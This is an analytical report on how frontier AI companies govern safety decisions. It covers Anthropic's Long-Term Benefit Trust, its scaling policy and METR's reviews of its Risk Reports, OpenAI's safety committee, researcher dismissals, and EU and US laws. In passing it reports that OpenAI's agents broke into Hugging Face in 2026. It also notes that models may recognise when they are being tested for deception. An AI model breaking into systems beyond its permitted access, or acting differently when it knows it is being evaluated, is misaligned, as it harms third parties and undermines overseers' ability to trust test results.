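At Anthropic, specialists write up the same result. If the new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the release and is the first person outside the product team whose agreement is required. If Anthropic's case rests heavily on the competitor's model, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report, so the decision then requires agreement from people who are not managers.

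At Google, the Launch Review forum or the governance function makes the equivalent decision. Outsiders can't tell how independent that decision is, because they don't know whether the forum consists of safety specialists, product managers or both. The earlier judgment about the model's level may matter more than the formal approval, because a forum told that a model has reached neither level has little reason to refuse it. Google should therefore let a specialist who disagrees with the classification challenge it before the forum.

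Anthropic's procedure has a different weakness. The board and the Trust approve Risk Reports, but not every release comes with one. A model launched between two reports might have only a separate analysis, which the policy does not clearly require them to approve. The policy also does not specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors played a major role, so the executives who want to release the model could call the comparison minor and proceed without approval. Sharma asked who ensures that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. One answer would be to let any trustee or outside director declare that the comparison is important enough to need approval.

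### What European and American rules require

The European Union comes closest to writing the three-lines model into its rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to define who is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

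The code divides the responsibility into four jobs and describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy this commitment:

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent council |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
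| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, and a large one may try to show that a different structure works as well. Still, the third row is a useful test of Anthropic's scaling officer. A chief science officer responsible for research would not pass, so Anthropic would need another executive to do the monitoring or a good argument for combining the jobs.

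The code is voluntary. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the largest models must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out these processes. The law does not require a safety committee, a responsible officer or an internal audit function.

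A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a precise promise is more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. If Google wrote that a named council would approve every model at a critical level, California could check whether the council had met. The state would find it much harder to prove that an "appropriate governance function" had not approved something. A legislature could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring companies to name the office or body that makes each decision.

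An evaluator must also find out which document the law covers. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. California may therefore be unable to enforce the policy's rule that the board and the Trust must approve certain Risk Reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it will require large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the 2026 amendments made the two laws similar. Summaries of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what companies must do.

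### What a management council can and cannot decide

Nearly all of these arrangements leave routine decisions to employees, for good reason. A council of senior staff can meet on the day a worrying result appears, read the test logs and question the engineer who ran the test. Its members know which safeguards have failed before. They can also step in while a model is still in training, when a change takes less work than it would just before a launch. Part-time directors usually learn of the result later, from a summary prepared by someone else.

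The members of an internal safety council, like those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, answer to the executive they are supposed to check. A member who delays a launch may cost colleagues their bonuses and then depend on that executive for a promotion. A chief executive who can fill the council with people unlikely to object will seldom have to overrule it. Council leaders may also have a product to defend. Microsoft's chief technology officer, for example, helps to lead both the company's technology and the council that discusses its risks.

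Expertise does not cure this problem, because an expert can understand a danger perfectly and still keep quiet about it. A company does better to let its council handle ordinary releases and to list in advance the cases that must go to a board committee for approval. Besides the first model at a new risk level, the list should include:

- any release on which the council is divided, or which the chief executive wants to approve against its advice
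- any release that the company justifies by pointing to its competitors' models
- any change to the thresholds that decide which models need approval

The last item stops managers from avoiding the committee by changing the threshold. An auditor can also easily confirm afterward whether each of these events happened, whereas a rule that sends "serious" cases to the board would let managers decide what is serious.

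A right to refuse a launch also means little if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma proposed that, before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including ongoing computing bills and broken promises to customers. He also wanted clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, and a written record, completed before the release, of who authorized any override. The financial model would help a council as much as a board, because its members would know what a delay costs before a dispute began, and a sales executive could not surprise them with the figure just before a launch.

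## Choosing members and keeping them independent

A company can influence outside overseers even though, unlike the members of a management council, they don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. It may pick them, pay them, decide whether they stay, or offer them a job when they leave. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) sets out the options and treats membership as one of five design choices, alongside a body's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources.

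### Who selects the members

The simplest method is for the company to appoint every member. Google did this in 2019 with an AI ethics council of eight outsiders, then canceled it just over a week after announcing it because employees objected to one member. Employees are unlikely to bring their worries to people they distrust, so a company should check for such objections before it announces the names.

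A company can also choose just the body's leaders. Meta picked the co-chairs of its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the co-chairs then helped choose the other members. A university or scientific academy could nominate members instead. That would make the members more independent of the company, but the nominators might know little about the work.

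Anthropic appointed the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, a majority of the existing trustees must agree to each appointment, and they must first notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Morley and colleagues had earlier written that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments.

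Anthropic's trustees vote on new trustees, but they choose them "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that management and investors have no part in the selection, which is true only of the vote. Consultation does not give the company a veto, and it can reveal a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed. It also lets the founders learn who the candidates are before the vote. If the nominating committee does have a say over the Trust's fourth board seat, the trustees have a reason to avoid a quarrel with it over a new trustee.

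Self-election keeps the choice away from management, but the trustees Anthropic first chose can pass their preferences on to later ones. It also gives each vote great weight when the group is small. With three trustees in office, two can choose a fourth, and with four, a tie leaves the last seat empty.

### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served on the Trust. Four were in office in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and one of the five places was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

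| Trustee | Term | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organization |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI safety researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
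| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
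| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science |

The Trust has not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano's departure, and again for parts of 2026. Vacancies matter more on a body this small than on a large board, because each remaining trustee has more to read and two people can form a majority.

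Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety work at a US government institute. Their expertise in AI risk had also brought them other roles that were hard to combine with the Trust. A company that wants experts with no competing ties will have few people to choose from.

### Whether the trustees need to be AI safety experts

Anthropic's October prospectus describes the Trust as a body of financially disinterested people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four present trustees cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, the last trustee who had, left in April 2024. This gap is the strongest support for Mowshowitz's judgment that the Trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

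Anthropic defends the trustees' mix of backgrounds by arguing that advanced AI will affect much more than technology. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it mentioned global health, international security and how democratic institutions work. When Bernanke joined, it listed the trustees' combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Shah had argued in January that the Trust needed people who understood competition between nations, because governments were adopting AI so quickly.

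Stubbs adds scientific experience. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He has also written about why AI-assisted research is hard to reproduce when a model can give different answers to the same question. Testing models for dangerous abilities involves a similar problem, though he encountered it as a user of AI.

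How much AI expertise trustees need depends on what they have to do. Their main task is to elect directors, and a former central banker may be better than an AI researcher at telling whether a candidate will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has also run an institution whose mistakes could harm people all over the world. A trust full of AI researchers might choose directors who understood the models but had never overseen a large organization.

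The argument for breadth is weaker for the Trust's other work. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the trustees receive the company's Risk Reports and must approve some of them. Suppose a report says a model behaved well in every test for deception. A generalist might find that reassuring, while a specialist would ask how often the model recognized it was being tested. The directors the trustees elected can't easily supply this expertise, since they too made their careers outside AI safety. So the people who best understand the technical evidence are mostly Anthropic's executives and staff, whose judgment the trustees are supposed to check.

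Experts may be less independent, because the field of AI safety is small and many of its leading researchers have worked with the people they would oversee. Christiano, for instance, had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. The Trust therefore shouldn't be filled with specialists, but it should still have one or two. They could question the evidence, and the other trustees could watch for excessive loyalty to old colleagues. The trustees could elect a specialist to the vacant fifth place without replacing anybody.

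### What the members gain

Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, reported that they receive none of its profits and that Anthropic pays them only for their time.

The Information reported on August 18, 2026 that the trustees are paid "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year", citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The figure comes only from that article, which has since been copied on forums. Trustees could receive that much and still be paid only for their time, because that restriction doesn't limit the amount. The Trust agreement and the final prospectus may give an exact figure.

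Generous pay can help or harm independence. If the work were unpaid, only rich people or people with another full-time job could do it, and they might not read a long report the week it arrived. But a trustee who comes to rely on, say, $300,000 a year has a reason to avoid a dispute that could end the arrangement. The sum would matter less to Bernanke than to someone on an ordinary academic salary. Five such payments would total $1.5 million a year, so Anthropic could easily afford to put several years' pay into a separate fund that it can't take back. Meta similarly put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019.

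A ban on shares also misses gains that don't go to the trustee personally. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that will give to philanthropic organizations, and the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Shah runs a large health charity, as Bahl did while she was on the Trust. Such charities are natural candidates for these gifts, and their chief executives care about funding. A good conflict rule would cover grants to a trustee's employer as well as payments to the trustee. It could require the charity to disclose any grant and keep the trustee out of decisions that affect the donors.

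The company can also come to treat its overseers as colleagues. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said he would lend his insight to its economic research. Someone who helps with a research program may find it harder to criticize the people who run it. But the research will also teach Bernanke how the company works, and its subject, jobs and growth, is not closely related to decisions about dangerous models. A mandate could keep oversight and research separate by letting trustees question researchers but not work on their projects.

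### Terms and removal

Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them, according to Zinner. Morley and colleagues explained that the short term lets the trustees regularly re-evaluate one another. A trustee who stops attending or turns out to have poor judgment can leave quietly at the end of the year, without anyone having to prove misconduct.

The same rule makes a dissenting trustee easy to drop. Suppose one of four trustees wants to replace a director who is popular with management, and the other three think this is reckless. A few months later, the three can decline to re-elect the dissenter. The public would then read that the trustee's term had concluded, which is how Anthropic described the departures of Bahl and Robinson in January 2026. Anthropic thanked them both and quoted their praise for the company, but didn't say whether they had wanted to stay. They may well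 have chosen to leave after more than two years.

Long terms reduce this pressure. Members of the Federal Reserve's board have terms of up to 14 years so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment. That would be too long for an AI company, since the technology and the expertise needed change quickly. A single term of four or five years, with one trustee leaving each year, would remove the need to seek re-election and still bring in new people regularly.

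An oversight body whose members serve longer terms needs a way to remove a bad member early. Under the Oversight Board's charter, members can be removed for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions about content. An AI company could similarly list grounds for removal, such as repeated absence, a leak or a hidden conflict of interest, and rule out removing a member for a vote on a director or a model. Whoever removes a member should have to give reasons in writing.

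At OpenAI, the Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board could replace an SSC member who had become inconvenient. They are a majority of the Foundation's directors, and a board can normally change who sits on its committees. California might get no notice, because replacing one person might not count as a material change to the committee's authority. Letting only directors without a seat on the company's board remove committee members would close this gap.

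### Jobs before and after

When Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to move to Stanford University in July. As a trustee, he shared the power to elect and remove most of the directors who oversee Anthropic's chief executive. In August, he left to join the chief executive's management team as Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

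The remaining trustees and their successors can see from Cuéllar's move that an overseer who gets on well with management may be rewarded with a senior post, which usually comes with shares. That gives them an incentive to please management, and the ban on holding shares doesn't remove it, because the reward arrives after the trustee has left. The move isn't evidence that Cuéllar favored the company while he was a trustee. He was an obvious candidate for the job because he had served three presidential administrations and led work on AI policy in California.

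When the job discussions began matters because the Trust added Bernanke in July, about a month before Cuéllar left, and a trustee who is negotiating with the company shouldn't vote on who will oversee it. A simple rule would require members to disclose the first serious conversation about a job and to stop taking part in decisions from that day.

A trust could go further by barring members from working for the company, or selling services to it, for a year or two after they leave. American audit rules impose a similar waiting period. An accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on the firm's audit of that company within the past year. A ban on trustees would put off some candidates, especially if it applied after only one year of service, but the pay that trustees reportedly receive partly compensates them fairly for such a limit. The ban need not cover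 jobs in government or at universities, since those employers don't reward a trustee for pleasing Anthropic.

Earlier ties also matter, though often less. Until October 2026, Stubbs was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and helped its members get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. He joined the Trust within three weeks of the announcement that he was leaving the role, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remains on the faculty's generative AI committee. One university's business is worth little to Anthropic, so the tie is mainly a problem for Harvard, which should keep him out of any choice between Claude and its competitors.

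### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is a technical expert who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI systems resist attacks. After Sam Altman left the committee in 2024, it consisted of Kolter and three other directors: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

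After the October 2025 restructuring, Kolter served only on the Foundation's board. The other three committee members served on both boards, as did Altman, the chief executive whose releases the committee reviewed.

Overlap between the two boards has advantages. A director who attends the company's meetings knows which products are coming and which teams are understaffed, and doesn't have to rely on a summary. The boards are also less likely to work against each other by accident.

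Holding both roles becomes a problem when they conflict. Suppose a director helps approve a business plan that depends on launching a model in March. In February, the same director, as a member of the SSC, has to judge whether the model needs two more months of tests. Voting for a delay would mean admitting that the plan was a mistake. The rule that safety decisions must ignore stockholders' interests doesn't help much, because the pressure comes from the director's own earlier choice. Three of the committee's four members hold both roles, so a majority could be in this position.

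The attorneys general limit this problem by requiring that two Foundation directors have no seat on the company's board. Kolter is one, and Christiano, who joined in September 2026, appears to be the other. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and so hears the plans but takes no part in approving them. This gives the Foundation most of the information it would get from a shared director, while avoiding much of the conflict.

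Christiano's appointment also reverses the comparison with Anthropic. He was one of the Trust's first members and its last AI safety researcher, and he now helps oversee Anthropic's main competitor. He helped develop the method of training models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, so he too has old ties to the company he oversees. The attorneys general's conditions don't require a second independent director to sit on the SSC. Two outsiders on the Foundation's board can raise objections and ask for reasons, but they can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards. A stronger rule would require a majority of the committee to have no seat on the company's board.

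As with the trustees, pay needs a separate check, because a director of both organizations who received company shares would have a personal reason to want a launch.

### What one empty seat can do

Choosing members well does little if seats stay empty. According to loops, the seat Jay Kreps left in May was still vacant in early October 2026, so the Trust's directors were three of the six on Anthropic's board. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

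The effect depended on who needed a majority. The table assumes that directors vote in blocs according to who elected them, and that a fourth director elected by the Trust would have sided with the other three.

| Proposal | With the seat vacant | With the seat filled |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust's directors want to order a delay to a release | 3–3; the chief executive breaks the tie and the proposal fails | Passes 4–3 |
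| Management wants the board to loosen the scaling policy | 3–3; the chief executive breaks the tie and the proposal passes | Fails 3–4 |
| The Trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive | 3–3 if he votes, and he can't break the tie, so it fails; passes 3–2 if he abstains | Passes 4–3, or 4–2 if he abstains |

A proposal normally fails on a tie, so the Trust's directors would have lost the vote on a delay even without the tie-break. But when management needed the board's approval, as in the second row, the tie-break let a proposal pass that would otherwise have failed. The scaling policy requires the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy, but consultation wouldn't have stopped the change.

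Directors don't always vote in blocs, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected, might have voted for the more cautious option. The trustees could also have elected a fourth director before an important vote, if they had a candidate ready and the nominating committee did not block the choice. But two of the five trustee seats were also empty from Cuéllar's departure in August until Stubbs's appointment on October 21, and during those months Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' special shares. The Trust could have reduced the risk by keeping a list of vetted candidates, so that it didn't have to start a new search after a resignation.

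The vote count from early October may no longer apply. Anthropic adopted a new certificate for its share sale in November. The Trust kept its right to four seats, but they may not all be filled. The current list of directors would show whether anyone has taken Kreps's place, and the new certificate and bylaws would show whether the chief executive can still break a tie. Until someone checks these documents, it is safest to assume that the Trust has a majority of the seats but may not have a majority of the votes.

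## Getting safety information to the overseers

Even with every seat filled, Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect rely mostly on the people they oversee for information about the company's models. Overseers with full-time jobs elsewhere don't run tests or read logs. Managers choose what staff measure, which results go into a report and when to send it.

Managers can therefore mislead a part-time body without lying to it. They may leave out a strange result because they think it is a mistake, or mention it deep in a long document. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) fills more than 65 pages. A trustee could spend a day on it and still not know which tests the staff never ran.

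### Five channels

An oversight body needs several sources of information, because each of them fails in its own way.

| Channel | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | Gradual changes in a model's abilities or safeguards | Management picks the contents, and the facts may be months old |
| Advance notice of named actions | A decision that the body can still influence | Management need not mention an action that is missing from the list |
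| Direct access to staff | Doubts that a summary left out | Employees fear for their jobs, or see only their own part of the work |
| Outside experts | Errors that everyone inside the company shares | The company controls what the experts see and publish |
| Protected complaints | Misconduct by the managers who write the reports | Nobody complains, or the complaint stops at an executive's desk |

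Reports and notices both come from management, so both can leave out the same information. The other three channels let overseers compare management's account with someone else's. For example, an OpenAI director learned from an employee about an early test of GPT-4 in India.

### What Anthropic's trustees receive

The trustees' most secure right is to advance notice of certain major actions, because it is in the certificate of incorporation and Anthropic can't drop it as easily as a company policy. The two cited examples of such actions are transfers of a capable model and transfers of most of the shares, and neither is a public release or a new training run. Both examples come from the certificate in force before the share sale, so an evaluator should check whether the new certificate keeps the list.

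A person familiar with the matter told The Information in August 2026 that the trustees also "often attend meetings of the board of directors" and advise on safety and policy. The article doesn't give the number of meetings. Attending lets trustees ask questions and see how hard their directors press the executives. But trustees hear the same presentation as the directors, so attending is a poor way to discover what management left out.

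Most of the Trust's other information rights come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 is still in force). Anthropic must send the trustees each Risk Report after executives approve it, and must "regularly brief the LTBT" on model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy does not define "regularly", so two briefings a year might be enough.

The policy's most useful provision for a suspicious trustee is that "upon the LTBT's request, we will conduct a public or private external review" of a whole Risk Report or one section. A private review lets trustees check a worry without alarming the public or revealing anything to competitors. The company must also "obtain the approval of the LTBT" when it selects outside reviewers, and it can withhold from those reviewers only what the law or its legal rights require. According to Anthropic's published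 change log, the Trust has had these powers and the guarantee of briefings only since April 29, 2026.

The right has three limits. First, it covers Risk Reports but not individual releases or incidents. Second, Anthropic selects the reviewers, so the Trust can reject a weak candidate but can't hire a better one under the policy. Third, reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. In the rare case where trustees must approve a report themselves, they might have to vote before they see any outside criticism. Anthropic has promised to work toward finishing the outside review before such votes and may later require it. In the meantime, trustees could refuse to vote until they have read the review.

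The scaling policy does not require anyone to tell the trustees about complaints from staff. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board receives a summary of reports every quarter and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. The trustees elect most of the directors and might want to know how those directors responded. Sending the trustees the same quarterly summary would take almost no effort.

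The policy gives ordinary employees an important way to help by requiring Anthropic to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them. If a report left out a failed test, some of those readers would probably notice. But they would need to know how to reach a trustee and that the company would not punish them for doing so.

The board can change the scaling policy, so these rights are less secure than a right written into the certificate. A company that wants them to last should put the basic ones, such as the right to reports and to outside review, in the trust agreement or the certificate and leave the details to a policy.

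### What OpenAI's committee receives

OpenAI's SSC can demand reports. When the company strengthened the committee in September 2024, it promised that its leaders would brief members on the safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, and on the results of monitoring after release.

The committee therefore has a stronger claim to technical detail than Anthropic's trustees. That is appropriate, because it may have to judge a particular model. Its members can also hear about business plans at the company's board meetings, which they attend as directors or, in the chair's case, as an observer. Anthropic's trustees reportedly attend board meetings regularly, but they have no published right to do so.

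OpenAI's promises are weaker on incidents. The Preparedness Framework doesn't list incidents that staff must report to the SSC immediately. It lets any employee report a suspected violation through OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns and commits the company to investigate, but it doesn't direct those reports to the SSC.

Outside experts reach the committee mainly through the company. In May 2024, OpenAI retained former government cybersecurity officials to support the committee's work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed account in late August. It is not publicly known whether METR also reported privately to the committee, which would have let it answer questions about confidential material.

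### The August report and METR's correction

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and the result shows how a nearly accurate report can still give overseers the wrong impression.

Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, and automation could plausibly be the main cause. Meeting it is a warning that models may soon become dangerous much faster than the company can prepare for them.

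Anthropic published the report on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said publicly that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup at just below two and thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

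In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

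Someone relying on the public report would have believed that Anthropic had not reached the threshold and still had some time. A trustee was probably better informed, since the policy entitles the Trust to the underlying report. That trustee would have seen that the company might have crossed the threshold, but also that management had concluded "not yet". Both would have been right about the immediate danger but too confident about how much time remained.

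The error mattered because crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable" under the scaling policy, and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and is significantly redacted. GovAI called the threshold "a very high bar". A trustee who thought the company was below it had less reason to insist on a review. In Anthropic's defense, METR's staff had started work at the company on August 12, two days before the report came out, so Anthropic had not waited to cross the threshold before seeking outside scrutiny.

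Overseers could avoid this mistake by asking for the probability that a model has crossed each threshold, as well as a yes or no. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is large, the true figure could easily be above two. A trustee would react very differently to "there is a 45% chance that we have crossed this line" (an invented figure) than to "not yet".

The correction came nearly 12 weeks after the report was published, and 16 after the last date it covered. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company was by then improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the company would make as much progress in 16 weeks as it previously made in more than seven months. However, METR would not have been surprised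 by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic replied through Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan held earlier. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. In early November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in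 current ones.

### How much access an outside expert needs

METR could challenge the August report because it had seen much more than the report itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They did around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. A trustee with a few free days a month could not have done this work.

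METR had less information for its October review of the same report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument but not test results that were left out. A trustee who asks for an outside review should therefore specify that reviewers get access to data and staff as well as the document.

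Interviews alone can also mislead. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own estimate for the improvement of the models was a factor of about two. An overseer who only asked a few researchers how much AI was helping might have formed a less accurate impression than the Risk Report gave.

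The public can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that they made the work harder to verify. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding evidence from competitors, but not from trustees, who already receive confidential reports. An oversight body's mandate should entitle it to receive the unredacted review directly from the reviewer, at the same time as management, so that managers can't soften the findings before the overseers see them.

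Outside review can also improve the next report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February report. The second accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public version. Each time, trustees could ask management to list such changes and explain why it rejected any of them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak to an outside AI safety organization.

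A week later, the researchers published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that the company had given him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

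OpenAI responded on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

The public facts don't show which account is right. A company that invites evaluators into its systems must be able to punish an employee who gives the evaluators secrets they have no permission to see. It could use the same rule against an employee who told them something embarrassing. Outsiders would need to compare the messages with the written policy, but OpenAI has not published the messages.

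The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. If staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they are safest saying very little, which makes METR's interviews less useful. The researchers warned of this in their letter, which described former colleagues as "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

They addressed the letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The SSC is an obvious place to send such a complaint, since most of its power depends on hearing from people who know the models. Chan quotes a reply from the company but none from the committee, and there is no public sign that its members examined the evidence. They could have done so without publishing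 the details. A short statement that members who don't work for OpenAI had read the file would have reassured the remaining staff more than the company's own assurance.

The case suggests two rules for any company that uses outside evaluators. The company should give each employee who works with them a written list of what they may discuss, and name someone to decide doubtful cases within a day. The oversight body should also review the evidence before management dismisses a safety researcher over contact with an evaluator. Managers could still suspend the researcher's access to secrets immediately, so that a real leak would not continue during the review.

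### What the law requires companies to pass on

California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but it covers only some employees and only reports made to certain recipients. It applies to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a product engineer who happened to notice a problem might not.

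A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting information that gives the employee reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

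Outside evaluators are not on that list, so under the law's wording, an employee who tells METR about a danger can't rely on this protection merely because METR is investigating for the company. Anthropic's trustees aren't on it either, unless a court decides they count as having authority over staff. Other California employment laws may help, but an employee shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether they do. A company can close the gap itself by promising in writing to treat a report to its oversight body like a report to the attorney general.

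Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

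That quarterly duty does not cover everyone on the two main oversight bodies. Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors of the company, so the law does not require Anthropic to show them anything. At OpenAI, the three SSC members who sit on the company's board should receive the reports. Kolter, the chair, is a director only of the Foundation, so the company could arguably leave him out, even though he is the member with the fewest ties to it. The same applies to Paul Christiano, who also serves only the Foundation. Both bodies should ask their companies to agree by contract to send them the quarterly reports.

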